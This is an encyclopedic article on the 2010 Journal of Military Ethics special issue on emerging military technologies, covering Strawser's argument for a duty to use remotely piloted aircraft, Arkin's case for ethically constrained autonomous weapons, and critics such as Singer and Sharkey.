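# The Journal of Military Ethics 2010 special issue on emerging military technologies

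## How the issue came about and what it contained

The *Journal of Military Ethics* (JME) is a peer-reviewed journal on the morality of war and military service. In late 2010 it devoted volume 9, number 4, to the ethics of new military technologies, chiefly robots, cyberwarfare and the enhancement of soldiers. George Lucas, a philosopher who held the chair in ethics at the US Naval Academy, wrote the introduction. Much of the issue concerns remotely piloted aircraft (called drones in the press), whose flight and weapons people control from elsewhere, and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decisions once activated.

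The United States was then fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan and rapidly buying unmanned machines. At a congressional hearing in March 2010, the chairman said the Defense Department's stock of unmanned aircraft had grown from 167 in 2002 to more than 7,000 (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Rise of the Drones*, 2011). The force that invaded Iraq in 2003 had no ground robots, but by 2010 there were over 12,000.

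### The Naval Academy programme and the military ethicists

The issue came largely out of a year of research at the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership, the Naval Academy's think tank on ethics and military policy. The Center devoted its research fellowships for fiscal year 2010 to the topic "Ethics and Emerging Military Technologies". Arizona State University, Case Western Reserve University, California Polytechnic State University and the Naval Postgraduate School joined the work. According to ASU News' *Garreau to attend McCain Conference at Naval Academy* (2010), the year culminated in the McCain Conference at Annapolis on 22 and 23 April 2010. The conference is a yearly meeting of the service academies and allied institutions. Cindy McCain pays for it, according to the Stockdale Center's *McCain Conference Video* page. The 2010 meeting was titled "New Warriors/New Weapons".

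Several of the issue's contributors were already colleagues. Lucas, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, the philosopher Patrick Lin and the Stockdale Center's research director, Edward Barrett, belonged to the same working group on military robots and co-wrote *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* with Marchant, Allenby and others. Lin spoke on enhanced soldiers on the first day of the McCain Conference, according to the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's *Our invited talks and meetings*.

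Two other contributors, Bradley Strawser and Randall Dipert, had already presented on their articles' subjects at the International Society for Military Ethics (ISME), a society of officers, academics and teachers that meets every year. The International Society for Military Ethics' *2010 ISME Program* (2010) lists a session in San Diego in January 2010, three months before the McCain Conference, with Strawser on "UAVs as Ethically Obligatory" and Dipert on "The Ethics of Cyberwarfare". Barrett chaired the session. Allhoff, Ford and Henschke (2017), in *The Asia-Pacific Chapter of the International Society for Military Ethics*, trace the society to a gathering of officers at the Hastings Center in New York in 1979. It took its present name in 2005, partly because the old one, which began "Joint Services", suggested a government mandate.

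Neither the International Society for Military Ethics nor the Journal of Military Ethics appears to claim a formal tie to the other. The society's website lists the journal among outside resources, next to the Stockdale Center and the Carnegie Council, and does not claim that the society owns or sponsors it. They were connected through a small field in which the same people chaired the panels and wrote the articles.

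### Just war theory and human control

Most of the contributors argue within, or against, just war theory, the tradition of moral argument about when a state may go to war and how it may fight. Allenby (2013), in *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War*, lists the tests of *jus ad bellum*, which covers the decision to go to war: a just cause such as self-defence, right intention, public declaration by a proper authority, last resort, a probability of success, and proportionality. The last-resort test raises the question of whether a state may disable a rival's military computers while diplomats are still talking, if doing so kills nobody. The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's *US Naval Academy Professor to Discuss War Technologies and Ethics* (2011) announced a lecture in which Lucas would argue that different readings of the last-resort principle raise or lower the threshold for war.

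*Jus in bello* governs conduct in war and binds both sides, whoever began it. Under its rule of distinction, soldiers may aim attacks only at combatants and military objects, so a gunner may shell an ammunition depot but not a market, even if its shoppers support the enemy. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain. Flattening a full apartment block to kill one sentry would break this rule, even if the sentry were the only intended target. (*Jus ad bellum* has a separate proportionality test, which weighs the war as a whole.) Barrett told the House hearing that soldiers must also take additional risks to spare innocents, a demand that is hard to reconcile with any weapon whose operator is in no danger.

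Writers on military robots also describe the human's role by its place relative to the "loop" of finding and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, someone must approve each attack, as the distant crew of an armed Predator aircraft does. A human on the loop can watch and stop attacks. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Military 2.0* (2010), an advance text of Lin's article, the Phalanx shipboard gun has a fully automatic mode in which it identifies, tracks and shoots down incoming missiles. A sailor who supervises it in that mode is on the loop. With a human out of the loop, nobody is involved after launch. The Israeli Harpy circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it.

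The Navy's own leadership was also considering where to put the human. In the Brookings Institution's *The Future of Unmanned Naval Technologies* (2009), Admiral Gary Roughead, then Chief of Naval Operations, described a visit to a laboratory whose engineers had just rebuilt a robot to put a person back in the loop. He said the machine would have performed much better without one, and that he could find no reason for the change except that somebody wanted a man there. His example seems to have been a robotic arm, whose mistakes would do far less harm than a mistaken shot.

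### The brief to the Navy and the Marine Corps

*Executive Summary and Command Brief* (Barrett, 2010) set out the McCain Conference's conclusions for Roughead, the Chief of Naval Operations, and the Commandant of the Marine Corps. The journal printed it at the end of the issue. It opens by warning that ethical thinking seldom keeps pace with the deployment of advanced weapons, and that these technologies were arriving on the battlefield aggressively. It names four of them: unmanned systems, soldier enhancements, non-lethal weapons and cyberwarfare. Congressional Digest's *Ethical Ramifications of New Military Technologies* (2013) later carried the text in a debate on drones, with a subtitle that listed advantages, concerns and strategic recommendations for unmanned systems.

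Barrett had given his own views to Congress a month before the conference, speaking as a civilian academic. He held that effectiveness and efficiency are moral duties for a democracy that defends its citizens with their money, and that a society must spare its soldiers unnecessary risk. Against this he set four difficulties:

- Cheaper and less visible wars could tempt governments to skip peaceful alternatives or to bypass the legitimate authority.
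- Distance might make operators careless of civilians. Barrett thought the evidence pointed the other way, since better sensors and less fear, haste and anger seemed to increase restraint, though his oral statement cited no study.
- In a counterinsurgency, local people may read the machines as a sign of weak commitment, and a ground robot cannot make friends with villagers.
- An autonomous weapon might fail to tell fighters from bystanders or from soldiers who are surrendering, and its errors might be hard to pin on anyone.

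He advised introducing autonomous weapons slowly. They should gather intelligence before they attack anything, then start with non-lethal weapons in areas that hold only combatants. They should be able to ask for permission, and humans should be able to override them. He allowed a possible exception for machines that hunt submarines, because these would only have to distinguish between friends, enemies "and perhaps whales". His staged plan is the most practical proposal from the organisers, but it assumes that trust in a robot can be built gradually, a point on which Arkin and his critics disagree.

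### The nine contributions

The issue ran from page 289 to page 431. It opens with two general essays, Lucas's *Postmodern War* (2010), which is the introduction, and *The Ethics Of Killer Apps* by Peter W. Singer, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution (not the philosopher known for his work on animals). Besides Singer and the authors already named, the contributors were the computer scientist Noel Sharkey and Colonel James Cook. The philosophy archive PhilArchive has abstracts for several of the articles.

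| Pages | Author and title | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| 289–298 | Lucas, "Postmodern War" | New weapons may make war more common and also less indiscriminate. |
| 299–312 | Singer, "The Ethics of Killer Applications" | Seven obstacles keep people from discussing ethics and new weapons properly. |
| 313–331 | Lin, "Ethical Blowback from Emerging Technologies" | Military robots and enhancements can rebound on civilian society and make war likelier. |
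| 332–341 | Arkin, "The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems" | Robots might come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. |
| 342–368 | Strawser, "Moral Predators" | Armed forces can have a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft. |
| 369–383 | Sharkey, "Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting" | Machines should not choose whom to kill. |
| 384–410 | Dipert, "The Ethics of Cyberwarfare" | Existing law and just war principles do not straightforwardly fit cyberwarfare. |
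| 411–423 | Cook, "'Cyberation' and Just War Doctrine" | They fit well enough, since war has always had grey areas. |
| 424–431 | Barrett, "Executive Summary and Command Brief" | Commanders need to attend to the ethics of four technologies already in view. |

Lucas starts from predictions by the Italian novelist and essayist Umberto Eco, made during the Gulf War of 1991, that war would become diffuse and decentralised. Eco called this kind of war "neoconnectionist", a term from models of the mind in which many linked nodes produce a result without central direction. Lucas contends that robots, nanotechnology, enhanced soldiers, non-lethal weapons and cyberattacks have realised this vision. He concludes that war may become the path of least resistance in a political quarrel, when it ought to be the last resort, but that the same tools may make force less destructive and help turn wars between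 states into something closer to law enforcement by international peacekeeping coalitions. Both could happen, because a weapon that spares bystanders in each attack may also lead governments to attack more often.

### Singer's seven obstacles

Singer gives seven reasons why people find it so hard to talk about the morality of new weapons: the gap between academic fields, the messiness of real war, money, cultural differences, distance, the suspicion that ethics is a luxury, and the fear of technology that looks like magic.

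Singer's evidence for the gap between fields includes a survey of 25 leading figures in robotics, which Kendall Haven conducted and released at an industry meeting in San Diego in October 2009. Asked whether they foresaw "any social, ethical, or moral problems" from the continued development of unmanned systems, 60% answered no, which is 15 people if all 25 replied. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 77%, and this sample was chosen by the industry's trade association, whose members had reasons to play problems down. The survey shows that some prominent people in the industry held this view, but very little about how common it was. Singer's comparison with genetics is more useful. The Human Genome Project set aside 5% of its annual budget for the ethical, legal and social side of its work, whereas a robotics student with a moral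 question had no professional code to consult.

Singer describes financial pressure on the Stockdale Center itself. When the Center invited him to give the Academy's annual ethics lecture, the head of a billion-dollar military contractor demanded that it withdraw the invitation because Singer had written that contractors should answer for abuses at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The Center had been courting the man as a donor, but it looked into the complaint and kept the invitation. Singer also quotes the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers on how a laboratory can accept military money for pure research, reword its next proposal with a military example, and after a decade or two be building what commanders ask for.

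Singer considers real war messy mainly because the enemy adapts. In Somalia, for example, a gunman fired at American soldiers from between two kneeling women, with four children sitting on his back. Singer doubts that software could settle such a case when lawyers cannot, which is why he is sceptical of Arkin's "ethical governor", a proposed component that would stop a robot from using force unlawfully.

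Singer's pages on culture are weaker. He contrasts American talk of "efficient" aircraft with a Lebanese editor's description of them as "cruel and cowardly", which is a real difference in perception. But he then attributes Asian ease with armed robots to comic books and Shinto, and a few anecdotes are too little evidence for that. The passage on magic also rests on weak evidence. A Pakistani elder had said that the Americans must have the devil's power behind them, and Singer concludes that the man objected because he did not understand the aircraft, not because of civilian deaths. Singer's source for the story was an American special operations official who told it as a joke.

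Singer uses "distance" partly to describe where and when people make decisions. An operator thousands of miles away, or a designer years earlier, may determine what a machine does today, while the law focuses on the commander on the scene. He also uses the word for the growing gap between slow-moving law and fast-moving technology. He predicts that computing power, doubling every 18 months, will increase a billionfold in 25 years, but that rate gives roughly a hundred-thousandfold increase. Even that growth would outpace the Geneva Conventions, which date from 1949.

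The suspicion of ethics came up when an audience member asked Singer what he would tell a mother whose son had died in Iraq about why the laws of war should matter. He answered that her son had served something beyond himself, and that armies that follow the rules usually win. To support the second point, he cites Iraqi tribes turning against al-Qaeda in Anbar province, which is a fair example, and "over 5,000 years of war", for which he gives no figures.

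### The 2011 conference and the 2014 anthology

A conference called "The Ethics of Emerging Military Technologies" met from 25 to 28 January 2011, weeks after the issue came out. It was almost certainly the annual meeting of the International Society for Military Ethics (ISME). The society's archive lists a meeting for that year, and the 2010 programme and the society's *2012 ISME Program* (2012) both show it meeting from Tuesday to Friday in the same part of January. The issue is very unlikely to have prompted the conference, since organisers choose a theme and collect papers months ahead. The issue and the conference both drew on the group that had met in San Diego and Annapolis the year before.

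The issue's own effects are easier to trace. Ryan Tonkens wrote a reply to Arkin for the journal, and in 2014 Routledge published *Military Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, an anthology that Lucas and Strawser edited with Timothy Demy of the Naval War College. The anthology reprints seven of the issue's nine contributions, leaving out Lucas's introduction and the Command Brief. It adds ten articles from other issues of JME, including Tonkens's reply and pieces by Pauline Kaurin and Sjef Orbons on non-lethal weapons, so its table of contents is a poor guide to the 2010 issue. Two of its three editors had also written for the issue, so the book is weak evidence of interest among people who hadn't contributed. Citations are somewhat better evidence. PhilArchive lists 60 for Strawser's article, 23 for Dipert's, 6 for Lucas's and 4 for Cook's.

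## The duty to use remotely piloted aircraft

In "Moral Predators", Strawser argues that armed forces have a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft under certain conditions. He bases this duty on what commanders owe the people they send to fight. A commander wrongs a pilot, he argues, by putting them in danger when a just mission could be carried out without doing so.

### The principle of unnecessary risk

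Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes the principle in full. When X orders Y to achieve a good goal G, X must, other things being equal, choose a means that is compatible with justice, that does not leave the world worse off, and that does not put Y at risk of death unless the risk helps to achieve G in some way that no safer means could. An officer may therefore order a medic to run under fire to a wounded soldier if there is no safer way to reach him.

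In an interview for The Guardian's *The philosopher making the moral case for US drones* (2012), Strawser compared the aircraft with bomb-disposal robots. If a robot can do the job just as well, nobody should risk a human team. The argument for aircraft has the same form:

1. The cause is just, and so is the particular mission.
2. A commander gives a justified order to carry out an attack.
3. A remotely piloted aircraft can carry out the attack as well as a crewed one, and can observe distinction and proportionality at least as well.
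4. The remote aircraft spares the pilot a lethal risk that would have contributed nothing to the mission.
5. By the principle of unnecessary risk, the commander must not impose such a risk.
6. The commander therefore has a duty, other things being equal, to use the remote aircraft.

The first and third premises limit the conclusion most. The duty does not arise in an unjust war, because its pilots should not be attacking anyone. Strawser told the Guardian that he considered the invasion of Iraq unjust, so by his own premises there was no such duty in that invasion. The duty also lapses if using a remote aircraft makes the pilot less able to fight justly, because Strawser requires that protecting the pilot not "interfere with the agent's ability to act justly".

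### A commander's choice, with invented figures

Suppose a commander in a just war wants to destroy a mortar that is shelling a town. A crewed jet and a remote aircraft are equally likely to destroy it. The figures below are invented.

| Option | Expected pilot deaths | Expected civilian deaths | Is there a duty to use the remote aircraft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed jet | 0.005 | 0.4 | (the alternative) |
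| Remote aircraft, equal civilian harm | 0 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Remote aircraft, more civilian harm | 0 | 0.9 | No |

If the remote and piloted aircraft would cause equal civilian harm, the pilot's 1-in-200 chance of dying achieves nothing, and the commander must send the remote aircraft. If the remote aircraft would cause more civilian harm, sending it would prevent 0.005 expected pilot deaths but add 0.5 expected civilian deaths, or a hundred civilians for every pilot saved. The remote attack might still be proportionate if the mortar was doing enough damage, but the commander would no longer have a duty to choose it.

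Strawser's condition, read strictly, ends the duty when the estimated civilian harm from the remote aircraft rises above 0.4. A commander who counted every life equally would switch aircraft at 0.405. The two readings hardly differ in practice, so the decision depends almost entirely on how well the commander can estimate civilian harm.

Gross (2016), in *The New Way of War*, argues that the basic principles of the law of war could support a legal duty to use remote aircraft, because commanders should choose the weapon that best spares civilians. He accepts that no treaty or customary rule yet requires this, and he notes that under a universal rule, states without such aircraft would have to fight unlawfully or hardly fight at all. Strawser's duty avoids this problem because it binds only commanders who can choose between remote and crewed aircraft.

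### The six objections

The Other Side of History's *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024) sets out the objections that Strawser answers:

- Remote aircraft will lead to autonomous weapons. (He replies that states can develop the one and ban the other.)
- Remote crews cannot distinguish fighters from civilians well enough.
- Killing from a desk damages the operators or their judgement.
- The aircraft make targeted killing too easy.
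- Killing without running any risk is unfair.
- The aircraft make it easier to go to war. (He replies that any military advantage does so.)

### Precision

Crews may mistake civilians for fighters if their video feed is poor or unreliable. Strawser replies that the feeds are now good enough, that remote aircraft can fly lower than crewed ones, and that crews can correct the course of some missiles after launch. According to figures he cites, remote aircraft also killed far fewer civilians for each fighter killed than conventional forces did. For such data, 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) cites a paper Avery Plaw gave at a conference in Prague in May 2010.

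Such ratios rest on weak counts for Pakistan, where independent observers often could not reach the strike sites. According to *The Great Drone Debate*, the most cited data, from the New America Foundation, come entirely from media reports, and there is no reliable way to work out the ratio of civilian to militant deaths. The sources that Gross cites differ widely. The foundation's later online count put civilian deaths in 2008 at 28, while a 2010 report for the foundation by Peter Bergen and Katherine Tiedemann put them at 175. Using the foundation's figure of 223 militants killed that year, the first count gives eight militants for every civilian and the second barely more than one.

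For earlier years, the same two sources differ in the opposite direction. The online count lists about 106 civilian deaths in 2006 and 2007, while the report lists nine from 2004 to 2007. The definition of a militant also biases the counts. The Foreign Policy Association's *The Morality and Effectiveness of US Drone Policy* notes that the CIA could in effect class every male of military age in a strike zone as a combatant, which would make almost any weapon look precise.

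The evidence from Afghanistan is better and goes against Strawser. Larry Lewis, a research scientist who advised the US military, studied air attacks there from mid-2010 to mid-2011, when "Moral Predators" came out. Law in Action's *Civilian Deaths from Drone Strikes* reports that he found attacks by remote aircraft were about ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than attacks by crewed aircraft. Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, who directed the Center for Civilians in Conflict, published the finding in the military journal *PRISM* in 2013. President Obama had said in May of that year that conventional airpower was far less precise than drones.

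Ackerman (2013), who reported the study for the Guardian, wrote in his opening sentence that drone strikes had caused ten times more civilian casualties than strikes by crewed aircraft. But the summary he quotes gives a rate per engagement, so crewed aircraft could still have harmed more people in total if they made many more attacks.

A rate also does not show that the aircraft itself was at fault, because the two kinds of crew may have had different targets, training or orders. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013), the period followed General Stanley McChrystal's measures to reduce civilian casualties from the air, and the number of drone strikes was rising steeply. The politics blog Duck of Minerva took Lewis's result as proof that the way armed forces use a weapon matters more than its design. That may well be right, but it does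 not make the third premise true, because that premise is about how well the aircraft does the job in practice. On Lewis's figures, an American commander in Afghanistan in 2010 could not assume that the premise held and would have needed reasons specific to the mission to believe it.

There are good reasons why remote aircraft could do better. Gross points out that they can circle for hours, so a crew can study who comes and goes and wait for bystanders to leave, and that their small guided missiles kill over a smaller area. But a missile that lands exactly where the crew aimed will still kill the wrong people if the intelligence was wrong. Gross also notes that a helicopter's unguided cannon may be more accurate than a laser-guided Hellfire in a street full of concrete dust.

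### Strain on operators

A pilot may kill people from a desk and then go home to watch a child's soccer match. Critics fear that the contrast will psychologically harm some operators, and that others will come to see the work as a video game and shoot carelessly. Strawser answers that operators who are in no danger are less tempted to break the rules and have time to assess a target, and that officers and lawyers could review every lethal decision. If the daily shift between war and home is the problem, he suggests moving the crews into the theatre of war, though that would expose them to some of the physical danger from which he wants to protect them.

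Later research gives little support to the fear of carelessness. Olsthoorn cites Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain who studied British crews of Reaper aircraft. Lee concluded that the crew of a Tornado jet flying low over a battle may be more detached from it than a Reaper crew thousands of miles away, who may have watched the same people for a long time.

Such closeness can also harm operators. Olsthoorn accepts that they can suffer post-traumatic stress and moral injury, the lasting distress of having done or witnessed something one believes to be wrong. *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* quotes Brandon Bryant, a retired US Air Force sensor operator, who said he felt no fear and that it was "more like I've had a soul-crushing experience". In an essay for Lawfare, Blair and House likewise reject the comparison with video games and describe the conditions that put operators at greater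 risk. Blair had flown gunships on three tours in Iraq before he flew the Predator.

First-hand accounts cannot show how common the damage is, because people who go to the press are not a random sample. *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, which analyses operators' memoirs, interviews and documentary appearances, warns in its subtitle of "the danger of generalization". Overall, the rate of mental health problems among remote crews appears similar to that among pilots of crewed combat aircraft.

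*Drones Risk and Moral Injury* argues that if the risk of moral injury is real, it undermines arguments like Strawser's for sending drones to spare troops from risk. Strictly, the principle of unnecessary risk covers only lethal risk, so most moral injury falls outside it. But Strawser also describes the duty more broadly, as protecting people who act justly from harm "to the greatest extent possible", which would include protecting them from moral injury.

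If remote and crewed pilots suffer it at similar rates, the remote aircraft is still better because it removes the pilot's risk of being killed. That advantage is small, however, against an enemy who can rarely shoot down a jet. By one account that Gross cites, a Predator or Reaper needs about thirty people to operate it and another eighty to analyse what it sends back. Even if each of them were no more likely to suffer than a jet pilot, the total harm could be greater.

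### Targeted killing

By the time the issue appeared, the United States was using remote aircraft to kill selected people in countries where it was not openly at war. Gross gives the foundation's count of attacks in Pakistan: 10 from 2004 to 2007, 36 in 2008, 54 in 2009 and 122 in 2010. Critics said the aircraft had made assassination easy. Strawser replies that this is an objection to a policy. He told the Guardian that if a killing is wrong, it does not matter whether the killers use "drones, a sniper rifle or a crossbow". In his view, a killing is right because the target has made himself liable to attack by threatening people who are not liable, whatever the weapon.

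Olsthoorn considers it somewhat artificial to separate the weapon from its use. He cites Pakistan and Yemen as places where governments send remote aircraft on missions for which they would never send a crewed one. The principle of unnecessary risk compares two ways of carrying out an attack. When the alternative is no attack, there is no pilot to protect, so the principle gives no reason to go ahead. Even a very precise strike also kills more bystanders than no strike. Strawser could accept all this and say that such missions need a separate justification, but then his argument would not apply to the cases that made the aircraft controversial.

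The nature of that justification is disputed. Enemark (2023) asks whether the American strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020 was war, policing or punishment. Police may not normally kill a suspect they could arrest, so a strike that just war theory permits could still be wrong if judged as policing.

Some critics said that local people regard the aircraft as cowardly and turn against the side that uses them. Strawser first responds "So be it", but then grants that armed forces should not use the aircraft if studies prove that they make it harder to win people over. The available testimony comes from interested parties. According to Olsthoorn, a Pakistani Taliban commander claimed that every drone attack brought him three or four suicide bombers. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said he saw little evidence of such an effect in Yemen. Neither claim shows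 whether people resent drones in particular or air attacks in general, and only resentment of drones in particular would be a reason to send a jet instead.

### Riskless killing

Strawser told the Guardian that he shares the common feeling that there is something wrong with killing an enemy who has no chance of hitting back, but that he sees no ethical problem behind it. He argues that a soldier with a just cause does not owe an unjust enemy a fair fight, just as police officers in a shoot-out with bank robbers need not take off their bullet-proof vests. In the article he also describes the aircraft as the latest step in a long history of moving fighters further from their enemies. The complaint is old. Gross recalls that the Second Lateran Council forbade the use of slingers and archers against Christians in 1139, and that knights hated weapons that let a man strike without being struck.

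Olsthoorn's examples help distinguish fairness from mercy. In the First World War, the poet Robert Graves declined to shoot a German soldier he saw bathing. Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the standard modern work on just war theory, sympathises with such reluctance but does not think the rules of war required it. Yvonne Chiu of the US Naval War College goes further, saying that soldiers who spare an easy target make a category mistake, because war does not promise combatants equal opportunity.

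Hall, in *Just War contra Drone Warfare*, defends a treaty against all armed remote aircraft, partly by appealing to the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill, whichever side's cause is just. Strawser's reply depends on denying this doctrine, since he argues that just soldiers may reduce their own risk because the enemy's cause is unjust. Someone who accepts the doctrine can instead reply that equal rights do not require equal danger, or else artillery and ambushes would be wrong too. To show that moral equality rules out remote aircraft, Hall therefore needs the further claim that soldiers may kill only because they risk being killed.

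Galliott's *Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection* also responds to Strawser. According to Hall, Galliott follows Walzer in holding that drone warfare violates proportionality, properly understood. Killing an enemy who cannot hurt his attacker prevents less harm, because he poses less of a threat. But he may still threaten others, as the mortar crew in the example threatens the town, so the objection is strongest where only the attacking soldiers would have been in danger.

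Walzer's own demand is harder for Strawser to meet. Walzer holds that soldiers must try to spare civilians and accept some risk to themselves in doing so, much as Barrett told Congress. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO pilots stayed above 15,000 feet. According to Gross, they flew more than 38,000 sorties without a combat death, but the height made their unguided bombs less accurate. NATO's bombing killed about 500 civilians. A crew in Nevada accepts no physical risk and so does not meet Walzer's demand.

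Olsthoorn thinks the test then loses its point. A remote aircraft can fly low without endangering its crew, and if a crewed one would harm more civilians, sending it would sacrifice them for a display of courage. This seems right wherever the remote aircraft is more precise, so the argument again depends on the casualty figures.

The crews are not completely safe, either. As The Other Side of History points out, an operator is a lawful target, and therefore so is a base in the United States from which crews fly missions. If an enemy could reach the base, using remotely piloted aircraft would shift some of the risk from the pilot to people living nearby.

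### The dispute of 2012

The argument reached a wider public in the summer of 2012, as Strawser was starting a post at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey. A Guardian profile on 2 August quoted him as saying of the aircraft, "It's all upside. There's no downside." He added that all the empirical evidence showed that they were more accurate. In the same interview he mentioned that several operators had suffered post-traumatic stress, which counts against his claim that there is no downside.

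Salon (2012) attacked Strawser's employment, arguing that a philosopher paid by the military could hardly condemn what it does, and called such work propaganda. A conflict of interest is a good reason to check Strawser's factual claims, but it has no bearing on whether his conclusion follows from his premises. In an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Transcend as *When Philosophers Join the Kill Chain*, the historian Mark LeVine wrote that the profile, if anything, played down the problems in the published papers. Bertram (2012), in *Philosophy, drone strikes, and conditional arguments*, disliked LeVine's account of philosophy but found his point about Strawser's conditional arguments disturbing. A government that wants to use Strawser's conclusion can easily omit the conditions on which it depends.

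Strawser replied in the Guardian four days after the profile. He wrote that he was not defending American policy, and that people who objected to targeted killing should object to the policy and not to "this particular way of implementing it". The Guardian later amended its headline and subheading, which it said had misrepresented his arguments, but left his quotations unchanged.

The Foreign Policy Association's commentary rejected the distinction and held that the abstract question does not matter apart from the policy. That goes too far, because a commander in a just war who has both kinds of aircraft must choose between them whatever the CIA does in Pakistan, and Strawser's principle helps with that choice. But his statement that the aircraft were in fact more accurate was a claim about how armed forces were using them, so he could not defend it in the abstract. He told the Guardian that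 the thought of hawks adopting his arguments without the caveats kept him up at night.

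## Whether machines may choose human targets

Strawser's duty moves the person out of danger but still leaves them the decision to kill. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that a machine could eventually make that decision better. Soldiers often break the laws of war, even after training, and he attributes many violations to fear, anger or revenge, which a robot need not have. With good enough sensors and software, he argues, robots could come to obey the laws better than soldiers do, and fewer civilians would die. He concludes that the research is worth pursuing vigorously. He does not expect the robots to be perfect and hopes they will never be needed, but he assumes that wars will continue and that armies will use autonomous robots in them.

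Arkin gives six reasons for thinking that robots could do better:

- A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target.
- It can carry sensors that soldiers lack, such as radar that sees through walls.
- Its designers can leave out emotions that cloud judgement.
- It need not fit new information to what it already believes. Arkin thinks this habit contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
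- It can combine information from more sources, faster, before it fires.
- In a mixed team it could report soldiers' violations, and its presence might deter them.

Many of the proposed advantages of autonomous weapons do not require a machine to choose targets. Better sensors can inform a human decision-maker, an unarmed robot with a camera can report violations, and the crew of a remotely piloted aircraft can already hold fire at no risk to themselves. Autonomy mainly removes the influence of emotion and stubborn belief, but software can also misinterpret evidence. In 2003, an American Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and its crew shot the jet down.

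Two later articles in JME question whether better conduct would justify building the weapons. Ryan Tonkens replied to Arkin in 2012, accepting that any such robots should behave ethically but denying that this was reason enough to build them. Nathan Wood argued in 2020 that a robot with no need to protect itself has little need to kill, since it can take the risks involved in disabling or capturing people.

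### What soldiers reported in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a survey by a mental health team from the US Army Surgeon General's office, which reported in November 2006. The team collected anonymous questionnaires from about 1,300 soldiers and 450 marines serving in Iraq, largely in combat units. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or obtain important information.

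| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

People tend to understate their own misconduct even in anonymous surveys, so the true rate of mistreatment in these units may have been higher. But combat units probably behave worse than the force as a whole, so the figures do not apply to all Americans in Iraq. Some respondents who "did not agree" that they would report a comrade may also have been undecided.

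The survey shows that soldiers fail, but it contains no information about robots. To show that robots would do better, Arkin would need their error rate in similar situations, which nobody had in 2010. A machine that never gets angry could still shoot a child whom any calm adult would recognise as harmless. The survey also suggests that clearer instruction from officers and sergeants could help without robots. One marine in three and more than one soldier in four did not agree that these leaders had made clear that troops must not mistreat civilians.

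Some of Arkin's other evidence is weaker. He cites a study of Vietnam veterans that counts men who had seen atrocities together with men who had committed them. He also reports that only 15% of 400 men interviewed in the Second World War had fired at the enemy during an engagement, though 80% had the chance. The figure comes from *Men Against Fire* (1947) by S.L.A. Marshall, an army historian who claimed to have interviewed about 400 infantry companies, not 400 men. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notes contained no sign of firing statistics, and that an officer who had accompanied him could not recall Marshall asking who had fired. The 15% is therefore best treated as a guess. Even an accurate figure would give Arkin's argument little support, since a soldier who will not shoot at the enemy is not committing a war crime.

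### The ethical governor

Arkin's proposed safeguard is the ethical governor, software that sits between the robot's controls and its weapons and can block an attack. He described it at length in a 2009 book. It takes its name from the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast, and it works in stages:

1. The robot's control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor compares the proposal with encoded prohibitions from the laws of war, and blocks it if it breaks any of them.
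3. It checks that the robot's orders actually call for an attack on this kind of target. Without such an order, the robot holds fire.
4. It estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and firing position and picks the least harmful combination. If even that would do too much harm for the target's military importance, it blocks the attack.

In one simulation, the governor stopped an aircraft from attacking fighters who had gathered in a cemetery. The simulation identified the people as fighters and the place as a cemetery, which a real robot would have to do itself.

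Arkin calls his results very preliminary and lists five "daunting" problems. Engineers must:

- translate the laws of war into a form that a machine can apply in real time
- guarantee that the robot's behaviour stays within those limits
- build perception that can tell combatants from noncombatants better than people can
- enable the system to adjust its constraints after a violation
- make clear who is responsible for what the machine does

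Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, points out that the governor has no sensors of its own and relies on information from systems that others have yet to develop. By itself it cannot tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. Singer calls it "vaporware", a design concept with no working product.

Even a finished governor would face the problem Singer illustrates with the Somali gunman, because enemies deliberately exploit the laws it would enforce. He adds that in the Kosovo war, one tank was parked in a schoolyard, and women and children rode on another while its crew took part in ethnic cleansing. In Lebanon, Hezbollah blackmailed civilians into launching rockets from their farms.

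Soldiers have no settled answer to such cases either, so Singer's examples do not show that robots would do worse. But robots that share the same software may be easier to exploit, because an enemy who learns which kind of human shield stops one of them can use it to stop them all.

### Distinction, proportionality and the case for a ban

Sharkey's *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010) begins with US military plans, dating back to 2004, to move in stages from a human in the loop to a human on the loop and then to full autonomy. Sharkey fears that autonomous weapons would violate the principles of distinction and proportionality, and that security services would use them to extend legally questionable targeted killings. He calls on international leaders to act before the weapons spread.

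His later article divides the problem of distinction into three parts. Cameras and heat sensors may detect a human being but reveal little else. Programmers have no definition of a civilian to turn into code, since the law defines civilians as people who are not combatants. Machines also lack the common sense to interpret what people are doing. The radar-hunting Harpy cannot detect whether a radar is at an anti-aircraft site or on a school roof.

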